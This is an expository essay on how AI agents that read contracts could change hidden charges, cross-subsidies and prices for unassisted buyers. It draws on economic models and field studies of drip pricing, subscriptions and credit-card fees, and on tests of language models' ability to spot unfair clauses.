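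A low price does not prove that the terms are efficient, however. Customers compare prices even if nobody reads the contract, so competition can force companies to pass on the $3 they save by dropping the breakdown clause. But companies will drop the clause whether it is worth $1 or $5 to customers. The $3 price cut leaves a customer $2 better off if the clause was worth $1 to her and $2 worse off if it was worth $5.

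An agent that knew how much the buyer valued the clause could tell these cases apart. If agents instead rejected every one-sided contract, they could push companies into offering the clause to buyers who value it at $1 and charging them $3 for it.

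## Economic models of hidden charges and who pays when some buyers avoid them

Buyers who find a bad clause may buy elsewhere, and this threat pushes sellers to improve their terms. But when a buyer finds an avoidable charge, she does better to stay, avoid it and keep the low headline price that the charge helps to pay for. Economists call buyers who overlook such a charge naive and buyers who foresee it sophisticated. In some models, each additional sophisticated buyer raises the price for everyone else, and AI agents could make many buyers sophisticated at once.

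### Why competition does not expose a hidden charge

The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competition could solve this problem, because an honest seller could tell its rivals' customers what they were really paying, offer them a better deal overall and win their business. Customers might also become suspicious without being told. If they all assumed that a price in the fine print was high, sellers would gain nothing by putting it there.

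In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson show why neither argument works when some customers don't think about the charge. They cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

Suppose a car rental costs the company $100 to provide. The booking page has a ticked box for satellite navigation at $20, which costs the company nothing to supply. Of every 100 customers, 80 overlook the box. The other 20 untick it and set up a map on their phones, which is a nuisance worth $2 to them. (The figures are invented, but the results follow from Gabaix and Laibson's formulas.)

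The charge brings in an average of $16 per rental, because 80% of customers pay $20. Competing companies use this money to cut the headline price, until they only just cover their costs:

headline price = cost − naive share × charge = 100 − 0.8 × 20 = $84.

A naive customer pays the $84 rental price plus the $20 charge, or $104. A sophisticated customer pays $84 and avoids the charge with effort she values at $2, so she gives up the equivalent of $86. The company loses $16 on her and makes $4 on each naive customer, so it breaks even with four naive customers for every sophisticated one. This is a cross-subsidy because the customers who pay the charge fund a lower rental price for everyone.

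Now an honest rival offers the same car for $100, navigation included, and advertises that the other company charges $20 extra. Gabaix and Laibson assume that advertising is free, which favors the rival. A naive customer who sees the advertisement learns that the charge exists and how to avoid it. She can now rent from the first company for $86 by unticking the box, so she goes back to it rather than pay the honest company $100. The advertisement has saved her $18 and cost the first company $20, but the honest company has gained no customer.

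Correcting a customer's mistake makes her less profitable to every seller, so no seller wants to correct it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The first company would like to drop its sophisticated customers, but it can't tell which ones they are. If it raised its headline price to drive them away, it would also lose the naive customers, who choose by headline price.

The honest company can attract sophisticated customers only if avoiding the charge costs them more than the subsidy is worth. If a share *n* of customers are naive, the rental costs a sophisticated customer 100 − 20*n* + 2 dollars, which is more than $100 only when *n* is below 2/20, or 10%. In general, the threshold is the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the charge itself. Below it, hiding the charge is no longer profitable. Companies would advertise navigation at $2, which everyone would rather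 pay than set up a phone, and the headline price would be $98, so every customer would pay $100 in total.

### What agents do to the price

Now suppose agents untick the box and set up the map for half of the naive customers, at no trouble to them. The naive share falls from 80% to 40%, so the charge brings in only $8 per rental on average, and the headline price rises to $92. The naive customers who still have no agent pay $112.

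| Share of customers who overlook the charge | Headline price | Naive customer pays | Customer who avoids the charge herself bears | Customer with an agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $82 | $80 |
| 80% | $84 | $104 | $86 | $84 |
| 40% | $92 | $112 | $94 | $92 |
| Just over 10% | about $98 | about $118 | about $100 | about $98 |

The new agent users each save $12, paying $92 instead of $104. The remaining naive customers pay $8 more, and so do the people who were already avoiding the charge on their own. These gains and losses cancel out exactly, because the company still breaks even and the cars cost the same to provide.

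The first person to get an agent saves the full $20, because one customer does not change the headline price. Her saving shrinks as others get agents, and if everybody had one, they would all pay $100, just $4 less than naive customers paid at the start. Getting an agent is worthwhile at every stage, since a customer without one always pays $20 more. As the number of naive customers shrinks, the total each of them pays climbs towards $120.

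This prediction is the main reason to worry about buyers without an agent in a market where others have one. However, Huang and Xiao (2026) detected no such burden on these buyers in a simulated rental market (*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*).

Agents can also make it harder for the honest company to attract customers. At a naive share of 10%, a customer who avoids the charge herself would switch to the honest company to save the $2 of trouble. A customer whose agent avoids it for her has no such reason to switch, because she pays less than $100 at the first company as long as anyone else there still pays for navigation. Gabaix and Laibson assume that avoiding the charge always takes some effort. If it takes none, their threshold falls from 10% to zero. Agents that make a hidden charge easier to avoid could therefore help it to survive.

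In practice a company might drop the charge sooner. If only 3% of customers paid it, complaints could cost the company more than the charge earned. Gabaix and Laibson expect companies to stop hiding each charge as customers learn about it, and then to invent new ones. An agent that reads every contract could shorten that cycle by finding a new charge before its user pays it.

The curse of debiasing applies to companies that sell the product, but a firm that sells agents can profit from pointing out hidden charges. Gabaix and Laibson expect outside advisers, such as the magazine *Consumer Reports*, to help expose charges, but they warn that advisers can have bad incentives too. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend actively managed investments, which give readers a reason to keep buying magazines. An agent could have similarly bad incentives if its maker earned commission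 from rental companies.

The results also depend on whether the company can recognise agents. If it could, competition would lead it to charge agent users the full $100. Of every 100 customers, 60 would have no agent, and 40 of those would be naive. The headline price for these 60 would be about $87, so the naive ones would pay about $107 in total, instead of the $112 they pay when the company can't tell the groups apart. With the breakdown clause, a company that recognised agents could offer the clause only to agent users. Detection therefore hurts buyers without agents when agents would otherwise have improved the contract for everyone, and helps them when agents push up the headline price.

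### When sophisticated buyers help the others

*Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of market. In the first, the deals that naive and sophisticated customers get are linked, and careful shoppers protect the rest, as in the informed-minority argument. In the second, their deals differ because one group pays a charge that the other avoids.

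The same agent can have both effects on a single rental contract. If it rejects companies that leave out the breakdown clause, it gives every company a reason to include it, which also helps customers without agents. If it unticks the navigation box but still rents the car, it raises the headline price for those customers. The effect on them therefore depends on whether agents reject contracts with bad terms or accept the contracts and avoid those terms.

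Armstrong and Vickers illustrate contrasting deals with the British bank account, which was free as long as the customer stayed in credit. In 2006, charges for unauthorized overdrafts and refused payments made up more than 30% of banks' revenue from current accounts, yet over three-quarters of accounts incurred none. In their adaptation of Gabaix and Laibson's model, a customer can avoid these charges by watching her balance carefully, which takes effort. Until the number of careful customers reaches a threshold, each additional one makes both careful and careless customers worse off, because fewer people pay the charges that subsidize the accounts. Above the threshold, banks switch to a moderate charge that nobody bothers to avoid.

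Consumer education can therefore do harm if it reaches only part of the market. In the rental example, a campaign that cut the naive share from 80% to 11% would raise the cost to each remaining naive customer from $104 to nearly $118. If it cut the share below 10%, each would pay $100. Armstrong and Vickers report a similar result from the economists Michael Kosfeld and Ulrich Schüwer, who modeled a seller that can partly tell the two groups apart. In that model, education can reduce welfare unless it reaches enough people to make sellers stop hiding the charge.

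Some of the harm in these education models is wasted effort, since every newly educated customer spends $2 worth of effort to avoid something that costs the company nothing to supply. Agents would eliminate that waste. But they would also remove the point at which the market switches to honest pricing, so the transfer from unassisted customers could continue as long as any of them remained.

A legal limit on the charge would reduce the transfer. Suppose the law capped the navigation charge at $10 when 40% of customers were unassisted. The headline price, which is all that agent users pay, would rise from $92 to $96, while the total for unassisted customers would fall from $112 to $106. People with agents would therefore have a financial reason to oppose the cap. Armstrong and Vickers expect such conflicts wherever one group's charges fund another group's low prices. The importance of the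 conflict depends partly on who is in each group. Armstrong and Vickers had limited evidence but thought it plausible that people who pay overdraft charges are poorer on average than those who don't.

Their analysis of overdraft settings also suggests why the way people get an agent matters. Letting customers switch off automatic overdrafts would do little for naive customers, who don't expect to need the setting. Switching overdrafts off by default would protect them even if they never thought about it, though they would face the inconvenience of refused payments. An agent that people have to find and set up is like the first policy, so it may mostly reach customers who already suspect that the fine print will cost them money.

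### When sellers keep the money

In the rental example, the headline price can always fall far enough to return the whole charge to customers, but this isn't true of every market. Say a bank account costs $10 a year to run, and 80% of customers pay an overlooked charge of $20. Competition would push the headline price down to −$6, so the bank would pay people to open accounts. If banks can't do this, perhaps because people would take the money and never use the account, the price stops at zero and the bank makes an average profit of $6 per customer.

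In such a market, the first customers to use agents gain at the bank's expense. If agents cut the naive share to 60%, the bank's profit falls to $2, but the account stays free and an unassisted customer still pays $20. Unassisted customers pay more only once the naive share drops below 50%. At 40%, the bank has to charge $2 for the account, so an unassisted customer pays $22 in total. Whether agent users gain at the expense of the seller or of other customers therefore depends on how much profit the seller was making before agents arrived.

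In *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017) study when a seller would expose a hidden charge in markets with this kind of price floor. In their model, nobody who buys the product can avoid the charge, so a customer who knows about it can only compare total prices or buy something else.

Competition can lead sellers to expose hidden charges if there are enough of them. Suppose a service costs $10 to provide and is worth $15 to customers. The visible price is stuck at zero, and every customer later pays a hidden $30. With three equal sellers, each makes $20 on a third of the customers, or about $6.67 per customer in the market. A seller that exposed the charge could win the entire market, but informed customers would pay at most $15, so it would make at most $5 per customer, less than it makes by keeping the charge hidden. With ten equal sellers, each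 makes only $2 per customer in the market, so exposing the charge becomes worthwhile.

But if the service is worth only $8 to customers, nobody who understood the price would pay enough to cover the $10 cost. Exposing the charge would destroy the market, so no seller would do it, however many sellers there were. Sellers are therefore least likely to expose a hidden charge on a product that customers would be better off without.

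A better alternative can have the same effect. If the $15 service competes with another product that leaves an informed customer $7 better off, she will pay no more than $8 for the service. Its sellers then gain nothing by exposing the charge. Sophisticated customers buy the better product, while naive ones keep buying the service. Heidhues and colleagues use this to explain why actively managed investment funds with high fees can survive alongside cheap index funds.

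Agents in this second case would help their users without changing what anybody else pays. An agent might move its user to the index fund, but the other fund's fees would stay the same. Agents could do more for unassisted buyers when the product is worth what it costs and no better one is available. In that case, Heidhues and colleagues find that sellers cannot keep the charge hidden once enough customers are sophisticated.

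### Depth and reach

All these models take the number of naive customers as given, but people may look more closely when a mistake would be expensive. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) models this response by letting customers spend time and effort to understand and avoid their own mistakes.

Their main example is a customer who needs to finance a purchase and can choose between two loans. One has fixed repayments, and the other has low minimum repayments and lets her repay early. A naive customer chooses the flexible loan because she expects to repay early, but then makes only the minimum repayments and accumulates interest. A sophisticated customer foresees that she would do the same, so she chooses the fixed loan.

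Balzer and Young call the amount a naive customer loses compared with a sophisticated one the depth of exploitation, and the share of customers who remain naive its reach. Becoming sophisticated is easier for some people than for others, and each customer makes the effort if it costs her less than she would otherwise lose. A seller that exploits its customers more deeply therefore has fewer naive customers left to exploit. With a single seller, its extra profit from naivety is

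[1 − *F*(*x*)] × [*x* − *L*(*x*)],

where *x* is the depth, *F*(*x*) is the share of customers who become sophisticated at that depth, and *L*(*x*) is the value lost because the seller has to distort the contract to set the trap. The seller chooses *x* to make the product as large as possible. It usually stops short of the deepest exploitation, because going further would lose it too many naive customers. This restraint also benefits people who never look into the contract.

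A simplified version without the distortion shows how help for some customers can hurt others. A seller has 100 customers. Spotting a hidden charge takes effort that 70 of them value at $10 and the other 30 value at $30. The seller sets the charge at $10, because nobody looks for it and the seller collects $1,000. If it charged $30, the 70 would look and avoid the charge, and it would collect only $900 from the other 30.

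Now a new tool cuts the effort of avoiding the charge from $10 to $5 for the 70, but doesn't help the 30. To keep all 100 customers paying, the seller would have to lower its charge to $5, which would bring in $500. It earns more by charging $30, which only the 30 pay, for a total of $900. The 70 each spend $5 of effort avoiding the charge instead of paying $10, so they are $5 better off. The 30 each pay $30 instead of $10. Charges and effort together cost the customers $1,250, up from $1,000 before the tool.

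If the tool removed the effort completely for the 70, the total would fall to $900, and customers as a whole would gain $100. But the other 30 would still pay three times as much as before. The seller had kept its charge low to stop the 70 from looking, which also protected the 30. Once the 70 look anyway, the seller has no reason to keep the charge low.

Helping the customers who find the charge hardest to avoid works better. If the tool cut the effort for the 30 from $30 to $5, the seller would keep its charge at $10 and collect it from the 70. The 30 would each spend $5 worth of effort to avoid it, and nobody would be worse off. Balzer and Young call a policy progressive if it reduces the number of customers who need the most effort to avoid the charge. They prove that a progressive policy that lowers the effort required either reduces the depth of exploitation or leaves it unchanged,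 and never makes customers as a whole worse off. A policy that mainly helps customers who already find the charge easy to avoid offers no such guarantee.

In one of the paper's examples, a policy makes it easier to become sophisticated, but only for the half of customers who already found it easiest. At full strength, the policy raises the share of sophisticated customers from about 30% to 50%, but it also raises the depth of exploitation from about 0.40 to 0.50, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. The policy looks like a success if one counts sophisticated customers, yet the average loss per customer, including the effort of becoming sophisticated, rises slightly, from about 0.36 to 0.375. In another example, a policy leaves customers better off while the number who are sophisticated falls, because the seller exploits them so much less that fewer need to protect themselves.

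Balzer and Young also consider protection that arrives after a customer has decided how carefully to check the terms, such as a cooling-off period. Customers then have less reason to be careful, and the seller can respond with worse terms. In one example, strengthening this protection leaves customers worse off until it protects more than about half of those who weren't careful. An agent that sometimes catches a bad contract at the last moment might have a similar effect if its user stops checking and the seller knows it.

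Their warning about making it easier for customers to become sophisticated applies mainly to sellers with market power. A single seller gains by limiting how much it exploits naive customers, because fewer of them then become sophisticated. If one of several competing sellers did this, its contract would look less attractive to naive customers and it would lose them to a rival. Under competition, the degree of exploitation therefore doesn't depend on how easily customers become sophisticated, and making it easier doesn't worsen the terms for those who remain naive. The cross-subsidy doesn't arise in this model either, because sellers offer the two groups separate contracts, whereas Gabaix and Laibson's rental customers all face the same headline price. Unassisted buyers could lose out in both kinds of market, but for different reasons.

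Balzer and Young model people's own understanding, so applying their results to AI agents is an inference, though they list technological advice among the things that make it easier for people to become sophisticated. Whether agents would be progressive in Balzer and Young's sense depends on who uses them. If the first users are mostly people who would have found the charge with a little effort, agents resemble the tool that helped only the 70. If agents come built into every phone and need little setup, they could help the other 30 most.

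The customer in the loan example may know every term of the flexible loan and still be wrong about how she will repay it, which is also a different mistake from overlooking a charge. An agent that reads only the contract would find no problem, since the loan is a good one for somebody who repays early. To warn her, it would need her repayment history.

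## Field evidence on revenue from inattention and on what sellers do when it shrinks

In the economic models, a seller that earns less from hidden charges either raises its visible price or accepts a lower profit, depending on how much competition it faces. Field data show how much sellers earn from these charges and how some sellers responded when a law limited a charge or made it visible.

Four business models depend on customers not reading or not acting:

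- Late-disclosed fees are mandatory charges, such as a booking fee, that appear only after the buyer has begun the purchase. This practice is known as drip pricing.
- Optional add-ons, such as damage cover on a rental car, sometimes come already ticked.
- Subscriptions renew until the customer cancels, so people can go on paying for a service they have forgotten.
- Penalty charges, such as late-payment fees, fall on customers who miss a deadline or exceed a limit.

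### Late-disclosed fees and add-ons

The strongest evidence on late-disclosed fees comes from a large field experiment on StubHub, a ticket resale website. Some shoppers saw the full price from the start, while others saw a lower price first and the fees only later. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2021) found that shoppers who saw the fees upfront bought fewer tickets and chose lower-quality ones. Disclosing the fees late made people spend about 21% more, according to *Buyer beware* (Foy, 2023).

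On a ticket site, showing fees upfront cut spending by about 17%. At least 28% of the lost revenue was due to people choosing lower-quality tickets, and the rest to people buying less. When the site made fees harder to see, sellers responded by listing better tickets.

Everyone who buys a ticket on StubHub pays the fee, whether or not they notice it. Disclosing it late leads people to buy tickets they would have turned down at the full price. Shoppers' click records show that late disclosure also makes prices harder to compare. An agent that added the fees before showing its principal any prices would have much the same effect as StubHub's upfront display.

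For Alma Economics' *Estimating the Prevalence and Impact of Online Drip Pricing* (2023), a study for the UK government, researchers bought one item from each of 525 websites and apps. They found that 46% of these sellers used drip pricing, meaning they added at least one fee during checkout, not counting delivery. The share was 72% in transport and communication and 15% in retail. The study covered only sectors where drip pricing was likely, so the 46% figure doesn't describe all online sellers.

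The median mandatory fee was 6% of the advertised price, and the median optional fee was 14%. Alma Economics estimates that such fees lead UK consumers to spend an extra £595 million to £3.5 billion online each year. That range is wide and combines mandatory fees with add-ons, but it is still more informative than total fee revenue, which includes money that well-informed customers would have paid anyway. For example, US hotels earned an estimated $2.7 billion from resort fees in 2017, according to a figure republished by Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, but some of those guests knew about the fee and accepted it.

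The UK researchers also found that sellers of the same product often charge the same types of mandatory fee but differ more in their optional ones. An agent looking for a concert ticket without a booking fee may therefore not find one, and has a better chance of saving money by declining optional extras.

### Forgotten subscriptions

Someone who keeps paying for a subscription may still want it, have forgotten it, or keep putting off the phone call to cancel. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment card replacements to tell wanted subscriptions from unwanted ones. A subscription normally continues if the customer does nothing, but when her card expires and the bank sends a new one, it continues only if she renews. Most people who value the service will presumably renew, while those who had forgotten it can let it end.

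NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals* summarizes a study of ten subscription services, based on data from a large payment card network. Customers were much more likely to cancel in months when they got a new card. The summary's chart of subscribers whose cards changed after 12 months shows their number dropping at that point and then declining at the same pace as before. If the new card had only brought forward cancellations that were about to happen, fewer people would have left in the following months.

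Einav and colleagues estimate that subscribers' failure to cancel roughly doubles a seller's revenue on average, so about half of the revenue comes from months that subscribers would not have paid for if cancelling had taken no attention or effort. In a 2023 draft, they put the extra revenue from inattention at between 14% and more than 200% depending on the service, or from about an eighth to more than two-thirds of a service's total revenue. In the same draft, they found more inattention among people who had taken cash advances, which they treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

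These estimates hold the number of sign-ups fixed. If agents reliably cancelled unwanted subscriptions, more people might try a service, and the seller would recover some of its loss. If the seller raised its price instead, fewer people might sign up.

Strulov-Shlain, in *Discussion*, a set of slides on the study, notes that the right remedy depends on why people don't cancel. An advisory agent that lists subscriptions helps users who have forgotten them, but users who know about them and dread the cancellation process need an agent that will cancel for them. Balzer and Young read the study as showing that people don't find it worthwhile to monitor such small charges closely. An agent that already reads its user's card statements could monitor them with almost no extra effort.

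### Penalty charges

Credit cards provide the most detailed data on penalty charges. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, examined 160 million accounts at eight large US banks. Between 2008 and 2011, the banks collected an average of about $58 in fees and $168 in interest per account each year. Late fees and charges for exceeding the credit limit made up more than half of the fees.

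Before Congress limited these charges, customers with credit scores below 620 paid fees equal to 23.3% of their average balance per year, more than they paid in interest, while customers with scores between 760 and 799 paid 2.4%. The banks also earned their highest profit rate on the lowest-scoring group, about 7.9% of balances compared with 1.6% overall. These profit figures don't adjust for the risk of lending to that group, but they suggest that the banks were not returning all of the fee money through lower interest rates.

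Some of this revenue comes from people who pay late because they don't have the money, so an agent that pays forgotten bills on time could eliminate only part of it.

### What banks did when the law limited their fees

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 restricted penalty charges on consumer cards starting in 2010. Banks could charge for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had agreed in advance. They could generally charge no more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if one of the previous six payments had also been late. By November 2010, $35 late fees were more common than $25 ones.

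Agarwal and colleagues estimated the law's effect by comparing consumer credit cards with small-business cards, which the law didn't cover. Total fees on consumer cards fell by 1.6% of balances per year, which would save US cardholders about $11.9 billion a year. For customers with credit scores below 660, fees fell by 5.3% of balances.

The researchers found no sign that banks raised interest rates to make up for the lost fees. Among customers with credit scores below 660, the best estimate is that interest charges fell by nine cents for every dollar of lost fees, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 61 cents. The evidence therefore favors little or no shift into the visible price, but it is also consistent with banks recovering about half of the lost fees that way. Banks did not noticeably cut credit limits either.

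Later work has cited this study as evidence of a partial shift from fees to interest. Huang and Xiao, who use it as a benchmark for their simulated rental market, say it found that 66% of the lost fee revenue moved into the visible price. The study reports no such finding, and 66% lies outside its confidence limit.

Agarwal and colleagues explain why banks might not raise interest rates when late fees fall. Perfect competition would force them to, but a bank with some market power has already set its interest rate about as high as it profitably can. A lower late fee doesn't make customers willing to pay more interest if they ignored the fee when they chose the card. If they had counted it as part of the price, the bank could cut the fee and raise interest by the same amount without losing them.

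Evidence from the UK, which capped the fees that rental brokers charged tenants, is similar. Tenants had tended to overlook these fees. Bakker and Datta (2025), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Regulating Junk Fees*, found that brokers absorbed 75% of the cost of the cap and landlords the other 25%, so tenants seem to have paid little or none of it through higher rents. Tenants saved £376 per tenancy, about 4% of a typical year's rent. Bakker and Datta estimate that the cap would have saved tenants only a little over half as much if they had been fully aware of the fees. Agents could therefore reduce the benefit of such caps by making more customers aware of the fees.

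Sellers do recover some of the money in other cases. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of a cap on the fees that US merchants pay banks on debit card purchases, which found that banks made up about 30% of the lost revenue elsewhere. Merchants probably watch those fees more closely than cardholders watch late fees, so the two cases aren't directly comparable.

The CARD Act also required banks to print on each statement the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years. The share of accounts paying roughly that amount rose only from 5.3% to 5.7%. This saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, about 0.5% of what the fee limits saved. Many people may never have seen this figure, since customers who bank online rarely open the full statement. An agent would open it, but one that only gives advice would still need the customer to increase the payment.

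### When a fee becomes part of the advertised price

A law can also require sellers to include a fee in the advertised price without restricting the fee itself. California has required this since July 2024. Skift (2024) reported that Airbnb users in California would see the total price before taxes from the start, including the cleaning fee and Airbnb's service fee. Users elsewhere in the US still saw the nightly rate first and had to switch to the total. Fortune reported that Airbnb started showing the total to everyone in April 2025, so this difference lasted less than a year.

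*Regulating Drip Pricing in Platform Markets* (Yang, 2026) studies how guests and hosts responded to the California law. *Clearing the Fog* (Jin, Wagman and Xing, 2026) examines price transparency in short-term rentals. Huang and Xiao cite both papers as showing that all-in pricing shifts fee revenue instead of destroying it, but they don't say how much shifts. Because they also misreport the credit-card result, their one-sentence summary is weak evidence.

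A rule like California's inevitably moves some fees into the displayed price. If a host charges $100 a night and $50 for cleaning, the displayed price will include the $50 even if the host changes nothing. Guests care about whether the total then falls.

In January 2019, after pressure from the European Commission, Airbnb began showing total prices to people browsing from the EU. People browsing from elsewhere still saw the cleaning fee only later in the booking. *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms* (Tran, Madio and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect in London, where the average cleaning fee was about £34. It compares listings in areas popular with EU visitors to listings in areas that attracted more visitors from elsewhere.

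Cleaning fees in the areas popular with EU visitors fell by about 2%, or 60 to 70 pence, relative to the other areas. Since both groups of areas had some EU guests, the comparison probably understates the effect of showing total prices.

Nightly prices changed more. *Cleanin' It Up* (2026), an update of the study, examines the quarter of listings that gained most when people compared total prices, typically because they charged little or nothing for cleaning. Hosts raised the nightly prices of these listings by 6% to 7%, or almost £8, relative to the others. The researchers found no such rise in New York, where Airbnb still hid the fees. They think some London hosts hadn't realised how much their rivals were charging for cleaning, and raised their own prices once they saw the totals.

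The hosts who raised their nightly prices most had earned little or nothing from cleaning fees, so this rise was not a matter of hosts moving those fees into the nightly price. It also affected people who still couldn't see the totals, such as an American visitor booking one of these listings from home.

### What these cases can predict about agents

London in 2019 is the closest of these cases to a market where only some buyers have agents. Some guests saw the full price and others didn't, while hosts posted one price for both. But the explanation for the price rise is that hosts could now see their rivals' full prices. An agent that adds up the fees for a guest doesn't show the total to rival hosts. Hosts would learn those prices only if they used similar tools.

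The London study can't test the cross-subsidy because everyone who books a room pays its cleaning fee, whether or not they expected it.

The credit-card study can't test this either, because the law protected every consumer cardholder at once. If agents prevented late fees for half of a bank's customers, the bank could still charge the other half, or even raise their fees up to the legal limit. So customers without agents could still be charged more, even though banks didn't raise interest rates after the CARD Act. The lack of a rate increase does cast doubt on the assumption that sellers must recover every dollar they lose. As in the free bank account example, the first agent users could gain mainly at the banks' expense.

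Agents could also reduce several sources of revenue at once, while each of these laws covered a narrower set of charges. The CARD Act cost banks about $23 per account per year, which they could apparently absorb, at least for the roughly two years that the data cover. A subscription service would find it much harder to absorb the loss of half its revenue, if that half came from people who would have cancelled if they had been paying attention. Card replacements don't show how such a service would respond, because they end some subscriptions every month, which sellers already expect and have presumably factored into their prices.

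Agents can also decline optional charges that all-in pricing laws don't cover. Industry experts quoted in the Consumer Watchdog article didn't expect California's law to change base rates for rental cars, because the extras that rental companies sell are usually optional. The traveller's $20-a-day damage cover could therefore stay out of the advertised price, but her agent could decline it. None of these studies measures what happens to a rental company's daily rate when many customers stop buying the cover.

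## Tests of whether AI systems understand terms and whether agents read before accepting

To save the traveller money on her rental contract, an agent has to understand the terms and look at them before it accepts. Researchers have mostly tested the two separately. To test comprehension, they give a model a clause or a contract and ask questions about it. To test conduct, they give an agent a task, such as buying a laptop, and record what it does when it encounters terms, a consent request or a misleading page. Models do much better when reading is their only task than when they have to read in the middle of another one.

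### Finding unfair clauses

Much of the work on comprehension uses data from CLAUDETTE, a project to detect unfair terms automatically. Legal experts labelled each clause in a set of online terms of service as fair or unfair under the EU's 1993 directive on consumer contracts. *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the dataset with 9,414 clauses, about 11% of which are labelled unfair. In one clause labelled fair, the company asks customers to check the latest rates before they make a call. A clause labelled unfair lets the company change its call rates at any time, without notice, by posting the change on its website.

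The model labels each clause, and researchers compare its labels with the experts'. Recall is the share of unfair clauses that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged clauses that are unfair. Juttu and colleagues gave five OpenAI models a list of what counts as unfair but no labelled examples. GPT-4o had 89% recall but only 29% precision. These figures are consistent with a test set of 942 clauses, 103 of them unfair. GPT-4o flagged 92 of the unfair clauses and 222 fair ones. The best of the five, o3-mini, flagged 94 unfair clauses and 126 fair ones.

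Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a program that called every clause fair would be right 89% of the time without catching a single unfair one, while o3-mini was right 86% of the time.

Precision also depends on how many unfair clauses the test contains. Juttu and colleagues trained BERT, a much smaller and older language model, on the labelled clauses, and it scored 89% on both measures, but their test seems to have used equal numbers of fair and unfair clauses. If only 11% of the clauses were unfair and the error rates stayed the same, BERT's precision would be about 50%, not far above o3-mini's 43%, and it would flag about 19% of all clauses. BERT flagged 20% of 937 unlabelled clauses from real websites, so perhaps half of those warnings were false alarms.

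In a contract with 100 clauses, 11 of them unfair, an agent with GPT-4o's error rates would give about 33 warnings, and only 10 would be right. The agent's principal would probably learn to ignore the warnings. An executing agent that rejected every contract with a flagged clause would hardly ever buy anything.

A newer model has much the same weakness. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fast, lightweight Google model, on 350 clauses from the same data. Its scores imply that it caught 162 of 171 unfair clauses but also flagged 74 of 179 fair ones. The researchers picked fair clauses with wording that often appears in unfair ones, which made them harder than average, so the result isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's. The model did worst on lawful clauses that limit the company's liability or describe what the service covers, flagging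 51% of them as unfair.

Badhe and Tiwari then had a stronger model analyze the errors on a separate set of clauses and write 11 short rules, including exceptions to check first. The same lightweight model, with these rules in its instructions, sorted 86% of the clauses correctly into three categories, up from 75%. Many of the false alarms therefore came from overly general instructions about the law, which a developer can fix.

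Other models make the opposite mistake and warn too rarely. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) tested two Gemini models and two small Llama models from Meta on legal tasks that included judging terms of service. The models tended to give neutral or positive answers when judging fairness. Whether an agent warns too often or too rarely may depend on which model its maker chose and how the maker worded the question.

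The CLAUDETTE labels also cover only some of what a buyer needs to know. Their eight categories are limits on liability, termination by the company, changes by the company, removal of content, arbitration, the place of any lawsuit, the governing law, and acceptance of the terms merely by using the service. These include two of the four things the traveller overlooked, the arbitration clause and the company's right to change the terms, but not the ticked damage cover or the refuelling charge. A model could therefore score perfectly on this test and still miss the charges most likely to cost her money.

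### Summaries that change the meaning

Arbel and Becher tested their own idea of a smart reader in *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* (2024), using GPT-4, an early version of Claude and other models of the time. According to the abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*, the models cut the length of contracts by 49% and turned college-level text into text that a fifth-grader could read, without losing too much of the essential information. As Arbel himself has shown, readability formulas are unreliable, so the comparison of individual clauses is more useful. It turned up several errors that could matter in a dispute:

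- The Wall Street Journal's arbitration clause preserves the customer's right to complain to state and federal agencies. The simplified version left this out.
- Netflix's terms rule out refunds only as far as the law allows. The simplified version said that Netflix cannot give refunds at all.
- Amazon's terms make the buyer bear the risk once a parcel is with the carrier. The simplified version said that the goods now belonged to the buyer, but not that she would bear the loss if they never arrived.
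- The Wall Street Journal can change its subscriber agreement, but a change takes effect only once the paper has communicated it. The simplified version suggested that the paper could simply make the change.

The Netflix error is especially harmful because it makes a term look binding when the law may override it. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that people mostly give up once they believe the contract allows a charge, so a customer with a legal right to a refund might never ask for one. A more faithful summary would only partly solve this, since "as far as the law allows" helps little if the customer doesn't know the law. The agent would have to look up the rules where the customer lives, which are not in the contract.

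The models in this study are several generations old. Some omissions arose because the software had to split long contracts into pieces, a problem Arbel and Becher expected to be temporary.

Some evidence also supports Arbel and Becher's fear that sellers will word terms to mislead software. Ioannou and colleagues, who were testing general robustness rather than imitating a seller, found that altering letters or words in legal texts could change a model's answer. A seller could go further by trying hundreds of wordings on the most popular agents and keeping the one they misread most often.

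### From the clause to the customer's problem

Agents must also apply clauses to specific situations, not just label or summarise them. The homeowners in Schwarcz's study had the right insurance clause in front of them but often applied it wrongly. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tasks for general-purpose agents, includes a similar problem. The agent receives a home-insurance policy and a medication leaflet, answers ten questions about specific situations, and cites the clauses it relied on. When it first reads one section of the policy, it learns that a new version has raised the deductible for water damage from 250 to 400.

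Another task in the same benchmark resembles the services the new consumer agents offer. A household asks the agent to check its card statement against its bills and subscription terms. The agent has to dispute each wrong charge for the right amount and give the right reason, cancel two plans, and send a report. If the same charge appears twice, it must dispute exactly one. Partway through, it learns that a price increase starts a month later than first announced, so a charge that looked correct is now wrong. An agent could miss this even if it labeled every clause in the subscription terms correctly.

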